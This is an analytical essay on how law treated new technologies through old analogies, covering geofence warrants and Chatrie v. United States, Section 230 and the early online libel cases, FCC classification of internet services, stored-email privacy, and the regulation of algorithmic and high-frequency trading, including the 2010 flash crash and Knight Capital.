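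The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that the robber had been talking on a phone. Police obtained a warrant for anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. They narrowed the list, asked for two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and then got the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

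The lower courts disagreed. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Constitution but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. An appeals panel said there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily shared two hours of data with Google. The full appeals court then divided evenly on that question.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. The majority found that the reasoning in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres, while those in *Carpenter* located it to an area of one-eighth to four square miles. Google also recorded an average of 720 locations a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could estimate which floor of a building a person was on. The government argued that two hours was too short to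 count. The majority replied that even a brief record can reveal a great deal, such as a visit to a doctor or a political office.

The majority also rejected the comparison with bank records. ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan instead likened location data to emails, photographs and documents. Many people use their location history as a kind of diary, and storing it on Google's servers does not make it Google's. This is still an old comparison, but a better one because it reflects why the data is sensitive.

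Techdirt's *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) argues that the ruling left little to celebrate. It does not ban police from obtaining location histories, as Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. The justices had also not agreed to review the trial judge's finding of good faith, so Chatrie himself may gain nothing from winning.

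By then Google had made most such requests to it pointless. In December 2023 it announced that it would move location histories from its servers to users' phones, where it could not search them for the police. This illustrates Lessig's point that code can regulate as well as law can. But Google chose to make the change and could reverse it, and other companies that hold location data have made no such promise, so the ruling is still useful.

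### What officials could have known

Joffe described the trouble with surveying licences in print 15 years before Mississippi sued Vizaline. California still has not adopted the distinction in the 2006 model rules, according to the Institute for Justice. This history doesn't fit Kim's theory that lawyers misclassify technology because they don't understand it. Surveyors understand mapping software very well, and North Carolina's statute even mentions geographic information systems. A better explanation is that licensed surveyors help to run the boards and have an interest in a broad definition of their work.

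Legislators also foresaw that phones would reveal where people go. In 1999 Congress required mobile phone companies to get a customer's express permission before using or disclosing the location of calls, with exceptions such as emergencies. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2002. Both laws were written for telephone companies, the businesses that could cause the harm at the time, but a map application can get the same information directly from the phone. A rule for anyone who records people's movements would have covered Google too.

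A defender of the old map rules could fairly say that they were not meant to deal with these problems. Nobody would want a surveying board to investigate wiretapping, and a rule about accurate boundaries is no worse for not covering emails. Germany's experience supports this defence, because it had a general data protection law as well as rules about maps, and the officials who enforced that law discovered what the Street View cars were doing. The United States had no comparable law. Its main mistake was therefore its reliance on narrower privacy statutes, not its treatment of an online map as a map.

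Correcting the law took years in any case. India relaxed its mapping rules eight years after the Mapathon. In the United States, *Carpenter* came nine years after Location History started, and *Chatrie* came 17 years after. During that time, police obtained records of the movements of many people whose only connection to a crime was being nearby. Most of them probably never found out.

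## Early internet services governed as publishers, telephones and post

In the 1990s, an online service could carry a message, store it and show it to the public. American law had separate rules for each, so one company could resemble a telephone company, a post office and a newspaper at once. The resemblance that mattered depended on who was suing the company or trying to regulate it.

### Publisher or bookshop

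Anyone who repeats a libel is normally as liable as its author, so a newspaper is responsible for the letters it prints. A bookshop or library is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel, because nobody can check every book on the shelves. In *Software & Internet Law*, Seltzer introduces the first cases about online services by asking whether a bulletin board is a library or a newspaper.

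CompuServe sold access to more than 150 online forums. One of them offered Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism, which an outside firm wrote and uploaded straight to CompuServe's computers. A would-be competitor of Rumorville sued CompuServe over several statements in the newsletter, including one that called the competitor's product a "new start-up scam". The lawyer Mike Godwin thought the competitor arguably had good reason to expect to win, given the usual rule about repeating a libel. But in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared the service to a library. CompuServe could not review an issue before subscribers read it, and there was no evidence that it knew about the statements, so it won without a trial.

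Prodigy, which had at least two million subscribers, advertised itself as a family service. In October 1994, an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher. The judge cited its use of software to screen posts for offensive language, and of volunteers and contractors who could delete posts that broke its guidelines. Prodigy had also publicly compared itself to a newspaper. The company said that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, but the judge found that it had editorial control even though that control was incomplete.

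The judge agreed with *Cubby* and thought most bulletin boards resembled bookshops, but treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated posts. Suppose two services each receive 100 libellous posts, and one deletes 99 of them while the other deletes none. Under the two rulings, the first could be liable for the post it missed, while the second would not be liable until it had reason to know about a libel. The judge expected the market to reward moderated services enough to cover the extra risk, but Stratton Oakmont was suing for $200 million, about $100 per Prodigy subscriber.

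A service that feared such claims would probably have deleted the posts about Stratton Oakmont at once. One post called the firm's president a criminal, and he later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) reports that the firm dropped its case that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling. The judge let the ruling stand anyway.

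### Section 230

Congress responded within nine months with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply.

The statute mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, so courts could have kept the bookshop rule. The Fourth Circuit decided otherwise in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, somebody posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to AOL that day, but more advertisements followed, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every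 two minutes. The court held that AOL was immune even if it knew about the posts. It reasoned that if complaints made a service liable, a service with millions of posts could not investigate them all and would delete whatever anyone objected to. The service would also avoid looking for libels, because finding one would make it liable.

These were reasonable worries, but Congress accepted a similar risk for copyright in 1998, when it shielded services from liability for users' material only if they removed infringing copies after receiving notice. The copyright system has led to many wrongful removals, but it shows that Congress could have chosen something between a newspaper's liability and complete immunity. Zeran could not sue the author of the posts because he never learned who it was, which he blamed on AOL's poor records.

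In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), AOL was immune from a claim over a gossip column, even though it paid the columnist $3,000 a month and could remove what he wrote. The judge thought it would be fair to hold AOL to the standard of a publisher, or at least a bookshop, but said Congress had decided otherwise. Seltzer notes that courts have almost universally followed *Zeran*. Congress and the courts quickly removed the penalty for moderation, but they also left libel victims without a remedy against online services that they had against bookshops.

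### Basic and enhanced services

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began studying the combination of computers and telephone lines in 1966, three years before the first nodes of what became the internet. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) describes the categories the FCC eventually adopted. A basic service only transmits information, as a telephone line does. An enhanced service processes what the customer sends or lets the customer use stored information, as voicemail and internet access do. Telephone companies had to offer basic services to everyone, including competitors, at published rates, but these duties did not apply to enhanced services.

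Oxman compares the telephone line to an oil pipeline and the internet provider to a refinery connected to it. The comparison usefully separates two things that customers experience as one. The FCC could regulate the line, which usually had a single owner, without classifying everything sent over it as a telephone call.

The categories did not settle what internet providers should pay for using local lines. Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies a charge for every minute of a call. The FCC's *MTS and WATS Market Structure* (1983) exempted enhanced services from this charge and let them pay ordinary business rates. The FCC explained that imposing the charge immediately could raise some users' costs as much as tenfold, and that it wanted time to avoid a "rate shock". The order says that a wide variety of users, including enhanced services, used local lines in much the same way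 as long-distance companies did, although Oxman says the commission concluded the opposite about enhanced services. The exemption was more a temporary relief for a young industry than a judgement that the industry was different.

The exemption lasted anyway. In 1987 the FCC proposed to end it, but withdrew the plan after intense opposition to what critics called a "modem tax". Next TV's *Dial-Up 'Subsidy'* argues that a policy with large financial effects came about almost by accident, because those effects appeared only when the internet boomed. The exemption became entrenched too, but in this case entrenchment protected new companies against established ones.

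### A month of dial-up

In *Digital Tornado*, a 1997 staff paper for the FCC, Kevin Werbach put access charges at roughly six cents a minute for an interstate call. That covered the local networks at both ends. A customer dialling an internet provider would have incurred the charge at only one end, or about three cents a minute.

Storren (1997) reposted a news story in which Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company, estimated that internet users spent an average of 45 minutes a day on its lines. At three cents a minute, that comes to $40.50 over 30 days. Many providers charged $19.95 a month for unlimited access, so if they had passed on the whole charge, the price would have risen to $60.45. The customer also needed a telephone line, which cost an average of $19.00 a month in October 1994, according to the FCC's *Trends in telephone service* (1996). With the line included, a month online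 would have cost $79.45 instead of $38.95. Someone who spent two hours a day online would have paid $146.95.

In practice people would have logged off sooner, so the charges would have reduced use as well as raising bills. Critics of the exemption wanted the charges partly for that reason. Pacific Bell blamed heavy internet use for brief service outages in Silicon Valley. In *Cyberjam*, Sidak and Spulber accepted that the internet brought large benefits but argued that the exemption caused traffic jams on the telephone network. They were right that a flat price gives users no reason to hang up. But the FCC had found that access charges were well above the extra cost of providing the service, so three cents a minute would have discouraged a lot of use that was worth more than it cost to provide.

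In March 1996 a trade association of small long-distance companies asked the FCC to regulate the makers of internet telephone software as telephone companies. Werbach compared these firms to the makers of fax machines, which sell products that use the telephone network but don't carry messages themselves. If unequal rules gave internet telephone service an unfair advantage, Werbach preferred to relax the existing rules for telephone companies.

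In 2005 the FCC took a more practical approach. It required internet telephone services that connect with ordinary telephones to handle emergency calls, but did not decide whether those services were telephone companies. A person reporting a fire needs to reach the right dispatcher on any kind of phone service.

### From Brand X to the Sixth Circuit

Dial-up customers usually bought a telephone line from one company and internet access from another, while cable companies sold the two together. In 2002 the FCC classified cable internet as an "information service", the term in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 that roughly corresponds to an enhanced service. Cable companies therefore did not have to open their lines to competing providers. Telephone companies that sold much the same broadband service had to open theirs, because the FCC had classified their high-speed lines as telecommunications.

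Brand X, a small Californian internet provider, wanted access to the cable lines. In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), the Supreme Court considered whether a cable company "offers" transmission if it sells transmission only as part of internet access. The majority compared the company to a car dealer, who offers cars rather than engines and chassis, while Justice Scalia's dissent compared it to a pizzeria that delivers and so cannot deny that it offers delivery. The Court found the statute ambiguous, deferred to the FCC and upheld its classification by six votes to three. Soon afterwards the FCC freed the telephone companies' broadband from the same duties.

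The classification also determined whether the FCC could impose net neutrality rules, which prevent broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for better treatment. In 2014 an appeals court held that the FCC could not impose the main rules on companies it had chosen not to classify as common carriers. The FCC reclassified broadband as telecommunications in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and changed back in 2024. Soon afterwards the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, without deferring to the FCC, held that broadband is an information service and set the rules aside.

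Both categories fit broadband poorly. Telephone law included price regulation that hardly anyone wanted for broadband, so when the FCC adopted the telephone category in 2015, it waived most of the category's duties. The other category gave the FCC too little power to stop a cable company from slowing a competitor's videos. Congress could have banned that without classifying broadband, but it never did. It is hard to say how much harm resulted. Broadband companies did not start blocking websites widely after 2017, though California and some other states had adopted net neutrality rules of their own.

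### Old email

People thought of email as post, and in 1986 Congress partly treated it that way. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act required police to get a warrant for an unread email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older emails, police could use a subpoena or a court order that required less evidence, even though a letter kept in a drawer does not lose its protection with age.

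The limit made some sense in 1986. Customers usually downloaded their messages to their own computers, and providers kept backup copies for a few months at most. A House committee thought that a message stored for longer was more like a business record in somebody else's files. Storing everything would also have been too expensive. The engineer John Villasenor has estimated that a gigabyte of storage cost about $85,000 in 1984, in 2011 dollars, and about five cents by 2011. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it gave each user a gigabyte for free and told them they would never need to delete another message.

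When storage was expensive, police could rarely get old emails because hardly anyone paid to keep them. Once storage became cheap, the same rule exposed years of private correspondence. Congress could not have predicted Gmail, but computer storage had been getting cheaper for decades, so it should at least have set a date to review a limit that depended on the price of storage.

Federal investigators used these weaker powers to obtain, without a warrant, about 27,000 emails belonging to Steven Warshak, whose company sold herbal supplements and charged customers for deliveries they had not ordered. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit applied the comparison with post more fully than Congress had. It likened an email provider to a post office or a telephone company and held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, however old. The court still let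 prosecutors use the emails because investigators had relied on the statute in good faith.

The ruling was binding in only four states, but large providers began to insist on warrants everywhere. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that the 180-day distinction had no principled basis. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require warrants for stored email, but the bill died in the Senate. One obstacle was that civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot get warrants, wanted to keep their access. Most people therefore got better protection about 24 years after the act, from a court ruling and from policies that companies could change.

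### Ranking, tracking and market power

The comparisons with publishers, telephones and post gave officials little reason to ask how a service chose what each user saw. A newspaper's editor chooses one front page for everybody, and a bookshop's customers browse the shelves themselves. A social media feed differs for each reader, depending on what they have looked at before.

Section 230 covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", so its drafters had thought about automatic selection. But they also praised online services for giving users "a great degree of control" over the information they receive, and wanted parents to have filters. They assumed that users would mostly control the selection, which stopped being true when platforms began ranking posts to keep people reading.

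Officials had seen some of the dangers of ranking before. Airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights, and they listed their own flights first. The Civil Aeronautics Board banned this in 1984. A regulator who thought of an online service as a reservation system might have asked about ranking much sooner than one who thought of it as a bookshop. Courts are still deciding whether Section 230 protects recommendations. The Supreme Court avoided the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The next year, the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore not immune. Other plaintiffs sue over a platform's design instead of its content.

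Online tracking shows more clearly how an old rule can fail. Federal wiretap law generally lets either party to a conversation consent to someone else recording it. In 2001 a federal court in New York applied this rule to DoubleClick, an advertising company that tracked people across thousands of websites. Because the websites had consented, the court did not require their visitors' consent. One party's consent may be enough for a single telephone call, since the other party knows who is on the line and can choose what to say. But a visitor to a website in 2001 probably did not know that DoubleClick was tracking them, and no single website could see the profile that DoubleClick could build from all of them.

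The lack of a general privacy law, however, was a choice, since officials understood the problem well enough to propose a remedy. In May 2000 a majority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Congress for legislation on online privacy. The next year the commission's new chairman said that it should enforce existing laws first, and Congress did not act.

The FCC regulated telephone lines because they were a bottleneck, but the services that used them seemed competitive, so market power was harder to see. By 1999 there were over 6,000 dial-up providers, according to Oxman. He advised the FCC to watch for anticompetitive behaviour but not to regulate on "the perception of potential future bottlenecks". Leaving these services unregulated was also a deliberate choice, and a fairly sensible one for dial-up. It worked less well for search engines and social networks, where more users make a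 service more useful or easier to improve, so a leading company is hard to displace.

Antitrust law still applied to these companies, but CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes how agencies have struggled to use it against them. Agencies can rely on evidence other than price when a service is free, but they have lost several recent cases. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, then sued in 2020 to undo the purchase and lost in November 2025. However, a federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

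### Whether earlier regulation would have done better

Oxman credits light regulation with much of the internet's growth. In 1998 American internet providers earned over $15 billion, compared with $4 billion for all of Europe. British users paid by the minute for the local call to their provider, so they were aware of the cost as they browsed.

The comparison supports flat prices for consumers, but it is weaker evidence for the FCC's exemption. Most Americans already had flat-rate local calls, thanks in large part to state regulators, and the exemption stopped a new charge from undoing that advantage. Internet services were lightly regulated themselves, but they also depended on strict rules for telephone companies. In 1968 the FCC forced AT&T to let customers attach other companies' equipment to its network, and a later version of that rule let people plug in modems without asking permission.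 Telephone companies also had to sell lines to internet providers that competed with their own services.

ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes early technology regulation, notes in *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* that people still disagree about whether platforms should remove more speech or less. It questions how legislators could have settled this 20 years ago with less information. It adds that laws often backfire, citing rules against online sex trafficking that can put sex workers in danger. This is a good argument against early rules on speech, but the delay on privacy is hard to excuse as a lack of foresight, since ITIF itself says that Congress should have passed a national privacy law "years ago".

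Black and Murray call the same period one of regulatory weakness and eventually failure. They say that no Western government wanted to be the first to regulate a medium that seemed to produce wealth and freedom, and that a few platforms had taken control by about 2010. Henry Perritt had warned that companies providing access would govern the internet through their contracts unless states intervened, and Lessig had made a similar argument about code.

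The correct warnings are easy to identify in hindsight. In 1996 officials also heard from Bob Metcalfe, who had helped invent the Ethernet networking standard, that the internet was about to collapse from overuse. A legislature that acted on every expert warning would have passed some very bad laws. Black and Murray are therefore more convincing about the years after the platforms became dominant than about the 1990s.

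But waiting for better information works only if legislators can still agree on a remedy once they have it. They know far more about social media than they did in 1996, but they are further from agreeing on one. Before 2016, according to CSIS, both parties broadly supported social media companies. Now many Democrats want to narrow Section 230 so that platforms remove more harmful material, while many Republicans want to narrow it because they think platforms remove too much.

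## Algorithmic trading governed as quicker human trading

Financial regulators had far more authority over trading than the FCC had over internet services. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could write rules for every stock exchange and broker, and it knew that computers were replacing people on trading floors. Even so, its rules mostly treated a trading program as a fast human trader whom an employer should supervise and whose orders should get the best available price.

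### Order books and fast traders

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose a market maker has posted both the highest offer to buy a share, at $10.00, and the lowest offer to sell one, at $10.02. It buys from people in a hurry to sell, sells to people in a hurry to buy, and earns the two-cent difference, called the spread. It loses money if the price moves before it can change its offers or sell the shares it holds.

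Most electronic exchanges fill the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the one that arrived first, so high-frequency trading firms compete on speed. They use computers to send and cancel very large numbers of orders, usually hold what they buy for seconds or minutes, and end the day owning very little. Some act as market makers, some look for offers that other traders have been slow to update, and many do both.

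### One second in 2005

When the SEC adopted its order-protection rule in 2005, it noted that brokers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange still handled many large orders by hand. The rule restricts trades on one exchange at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. It protects a displayed price only if a computer can trade on it immediately, so that traders on a fast exchange do not have to wait for a person on a slow one. The SEC thought this was often the difference between a one-second and a 15-second response.

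Prices could also change while an order was on its way. The SEC therefore allowed a trade if its price would have been acceptable at any point in the previous second. Suppose one exchange fills an order to buy at $10.02 while another is offering the share at $10.01. That would normally break the rule, but not if the second exchange's best offer had been $10.02 half a second earlier. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) quotes the 2005 reasoning that enforcing the rule at "sub-second time increments" would cost more than it was worth. The smallest interval anyone suggested to the commission at the time was 250 milliseconds, according to the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016).

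Fast traders were already working on a much shorter timescale. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, examined two products that both follow the S&P 500 share index, so their prices should move together. It found that when the prices briefly diverged in 2005, a trader typically had 97 milliseconds to profit from the gap. By 2011, the typical time had fallen to seven milliseconds. From the start, the one-second allowance was about ten times as long as the opportunities fast firms were competing for. It was defensible as a tolerance for honest mistakes, and brokers still had a separate duty to seek the best price for their customers.

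The rule also prohibited exchanges from programming delays into their systems. This made sense as a guard against slow trading floors, but it also stopped an exchange from slowing all traders down to make speed matter less. In 2016 the SEC reinterpreted "immediate" to permit very short delays when it approved an exchange that delayed incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second.

Other safeguards dated from a slower market. After the crash of October 1987, exchanges agreed to halt all trading if the Dow Jones index fell 10% in a day, but a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. did not trigger a halt. Some market makers had a duty to keep offering to buy and sell, but they could meet it with offers they never expected anyone to accept, such as a bid of one cent.

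The SEC did recognize that the market had changed. In January 2010, less than four months before the crash, it asked for public comment on high-frequency trading and other questions about market structure.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this account of the sale from a reconstruction by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

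Fast firms were among the first to buy. They never hold much for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. This raised trading volume, and the program sold faster because it based its sales on volume. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the program then sells 900. If fast firms trade the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has arrived.

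Between 2:41 and 2:44, the fast firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price fell by about 3%. In one 14-second period soon afterwards, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

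Individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved abnormally, so that someone could check the data and the firm's losses. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some orders to sell at any price were then filled at bids of one cent. In the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' earlier prices. The E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price by 3:08.

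Exchanges cancelled the trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price, but an investor who sold at 55% below it had to accept the loss. Most of the damage was therefore temporary, and the permanent losses were rather arbitrary.

The same company had made a sale at least as large in the previous 12 months, partly by hand, and it took more than five hours. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. A broker who watched the price collapse would presumably have stopped selling, so the old market had a built-in limit that was not written into any rule. Both the company's order and the pauses that worsened the collapse were legal.

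Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others while intending to cancel them. He had been spoofing in the E-mini futures market on the day of the 2010 flash crash. The SEC and CFTC staff report on the crash did not mention him, and people still disagree about how much he contributed to it.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and his co-authors had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, with codes that identified more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small. They classed the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On the three ordinary days, an average of 15 high-frequency accounts generated about 34% of trading volume.

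Kirilenko and colleagues then compared the change in each group's holdings each second with price changes in that second and the previous 20. As prices fell, this relationship changed significantly for the slower market makers but not for the fast traders. The fast traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000 even if they had kept everything they bought.

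This counts against the theory that fast firms caused the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour, though a correlation between holdings and prices does not establish causation. It also counts against the view that they are traditional market makers with better equipment. Traditional market makers tend to buy as the price falls, whereas the fast traders tended to buy just before it rose. On the ordinary days they made 34% of the purchases that accepted the best available offer, but 58% of the last 100 before that offer went up. We would expect this pattern from firms that buy from sellers who have not yet updated their prices.

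This finding is more awkward for a regulator than evidence of misconduct would have been. The fast traders behaved much as they always did on the worst day, so a rule against unusual behaviour would not have stopped them.

### Knight Capital

A single firm can also do the damage. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new software on seven of its eight servers and forgot the eighth. That server still had an old program, which the new orders accidentally activated. The program could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, and another firm took it over the following year.

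Before trading opened that morning, Knight's systems had sent its staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. The SEC had foreseen this danger and since 2011 had required brokers to have controls that would prevent it. It fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule. A person making the same mistake would have made far fewer trades before somebody noticed, so the poor supervision that destroyed Knight might once have only embarrassed it.

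### The race for speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that the problem is the design of the exchange. It processes orders continuously and one at a time, so one order always comes first, even if only by a millionth of a second. Suppose public news makes a share worth $10.10 while a market maker is still offering it at $10.02. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, and its competitors try to buy before it can. If the market maker and four competitors are equally fast, it has a one in five chance of cancelling in time. The other 80% of the time it sells at the old price, so it widens its spread to cover the expected loss, and ordinary investors pay the wider spread.

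Nobody in this example has secret information or breaks a rule. Faster computers do not solve the problem, because competitors buy them too. Budish and his co-authors found that as opportunities in the S&P 500 products they studied became briefer, the typical profit from each one stayed about the same.

They propose to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, perhaps ten every second. Each auction would handle all the orders from its tenth of a second together at a single price, so being a millionth of a second faster would hardly ever matter. The four firms in the example would instead have to outbid each other for the share, which would push its price towards $10.10 and leave the market maker with little or no loss.

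*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill, measured how common these races are. Trade records leave out the losers, who do not trade, so the study used about nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. It found about one race a minute in each of the largest stocks. The most common length was between five and ten millionths of a second, though many races lasted longer. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races made up about a fifth of trading volume.

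An average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading, the races cost 0.0042% of the value traded, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that the races cost about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange and should be treated with caution. Even if it is roughly right, the loss to an individual investor is too small for the investor to notice or for a court to hear a case about.

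### Repairs for firms and repairs for markets

Many of the reforms after 2010 deal with one firm at a time. The SEC rule that Knight broke requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. In the European Union, the MiFID II directive has required firms since 2018 to test their trading algorithms, limit order sizes, be able to cancel all their orders at once and tell regulators what they are doing. Firms whose algorithms act as market makers must agree to quote prices for at least half of the trading day. That duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, such as extreme volatility, when other traders most need buyers.

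Such controls help. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and several European share indices briefly dropped. British regulators, whose rules still resembled MiFID II, fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

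The CFTC proposed a similar rule for American futures, Regulation Automated Trading, in 2015. It would have made more firms register, test their algorithms and keep their source code available to officials without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly to the source code requirement, since the code is their most valuable secret. The commission softened the proposal in 2016, then withdrew it in 2020 and adopted three general principles instead. These require exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions, apply risk controls to orders, and report serious incidents.

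Rules that apply to each firm separately do little about the combined effect of many firms. Suppose 20 firms each own $50 million of the same shares, and each plans to sell after a 5% fall. An inspector at any one firm would find a sensible limit on its losses. But a 5% fall would put about $1 billion of shares up for sale at once, and the next fall would be worse. Something similar happened in 2010, when the pauses that firms had built into their own systems took effect at many firms at once.

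The measures that address interaction mostly apply to exchanges. In May 2010 the SEC was already working with exchanges on pauses in trading individual stocks. Since 2013 exchanges have used price bands, which for most large companies prevent trades more than 5% away from the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The thresholds for halting the whole market are also lower now, and a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggers the first halt. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020.

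Price bands are technology-neutral. They apply whether a faulty program, a panic or a typing mistake causes a sharp price move, and nobody has to work out who is responsible before they take effect. Bands on different securities can also interact badly. On 24 August 2015 they halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, which made it difficult to value funds that held many of the halted shares.

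Two other reforms are less direct. Regulation SCI, a 2014 rule, requires exchanges and other central institutions to keep their systems reliable, but it does not cover most brokers, such as Knight. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a combined record of orders across the market, because its staff had needed almost five months to reconstruct one afternoon's trading. The record helps officials understand a crash after it happens.

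None of these reforms removes the race that Budish and his co-authors describe. The order-protection rule may even have helped preserve it. The SEC now says the rule may have encouraged exchanges to keep matching orders by price and then time, instead of trying other designs.

### The case for faster trading

Defenders of fast trading reply that investors are better off than they were with human traders. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld tested this in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its quotes automatically, starting with some stocks and adding others over several months, so the three could compare stocks that had the change with stocks still waiting for it. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies.

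Trading was also expensive when people did it. The SEC reported in 2005 that hidden trading costs for large institutional investors exceeded $30 billion in 2003. Aquilina and his co-authors measured different costs, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the SEC's figure suggests that returning to the trading floor would be a poor way to save $5 billion.

Crashes also predate fast trading. On 28 May 1962 the Dow fell by almost 6%, with people handling every order. On 19 October 1987 it fell by nearly 23%, and some dealers stopped answering their telephones. The 1987 crash is weaker evidence than it appears for treating algorithmic trading as faster human trading, because many institutions were following a strategy that automatically called for selling more as prices fell. The strategy was slow by the standards of 2010, but it also involved many investors who each had a reasonable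 plan for limiting losses.

Budish and his co-authors compare today's market with one in which computers still trade but speed matters less. They do not want to ban fast trading, so the reply, though a good argument against a ban, does not answer them. A regulator who asks only whether algorithms do better than the people they replaced will not compare those two markets.

### Systems that learn

Older trading programs followed instructions that people had written. Newer ones learn from data which trades tend to make money, and this raises two further worries about how trading programs interact.

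One risk is that many firms will rely on the same model or data. Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, describes a warning from Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, that this could cause a financial crisis. If a hundred firms follow the same model's signal to sell, they will sell together even though they never communicate. The economist Tyler Cowen instead expects firms to use a growing variety of models, because they profit by doing something different from their competitors. Cowen may be right in the long run, but only if firms have many good models to choose from.

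In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology. It would have addressed Gensler's worry only indirectly, by making firms examine their tools. According to Frazier, more than a dozen members of Congress complained that the rule's definition of the technology was broad enough to cover spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

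The other worry is that algorithms will learn to keep prices favourable to themselves without anyone agreeing to it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several informed traders used reinforcement learning. Each algorithm tried different strategies and gradually favoured those that had earned the most. The algorithms could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, but they still ended up trading less aggressively and earning more than they would have under competition.

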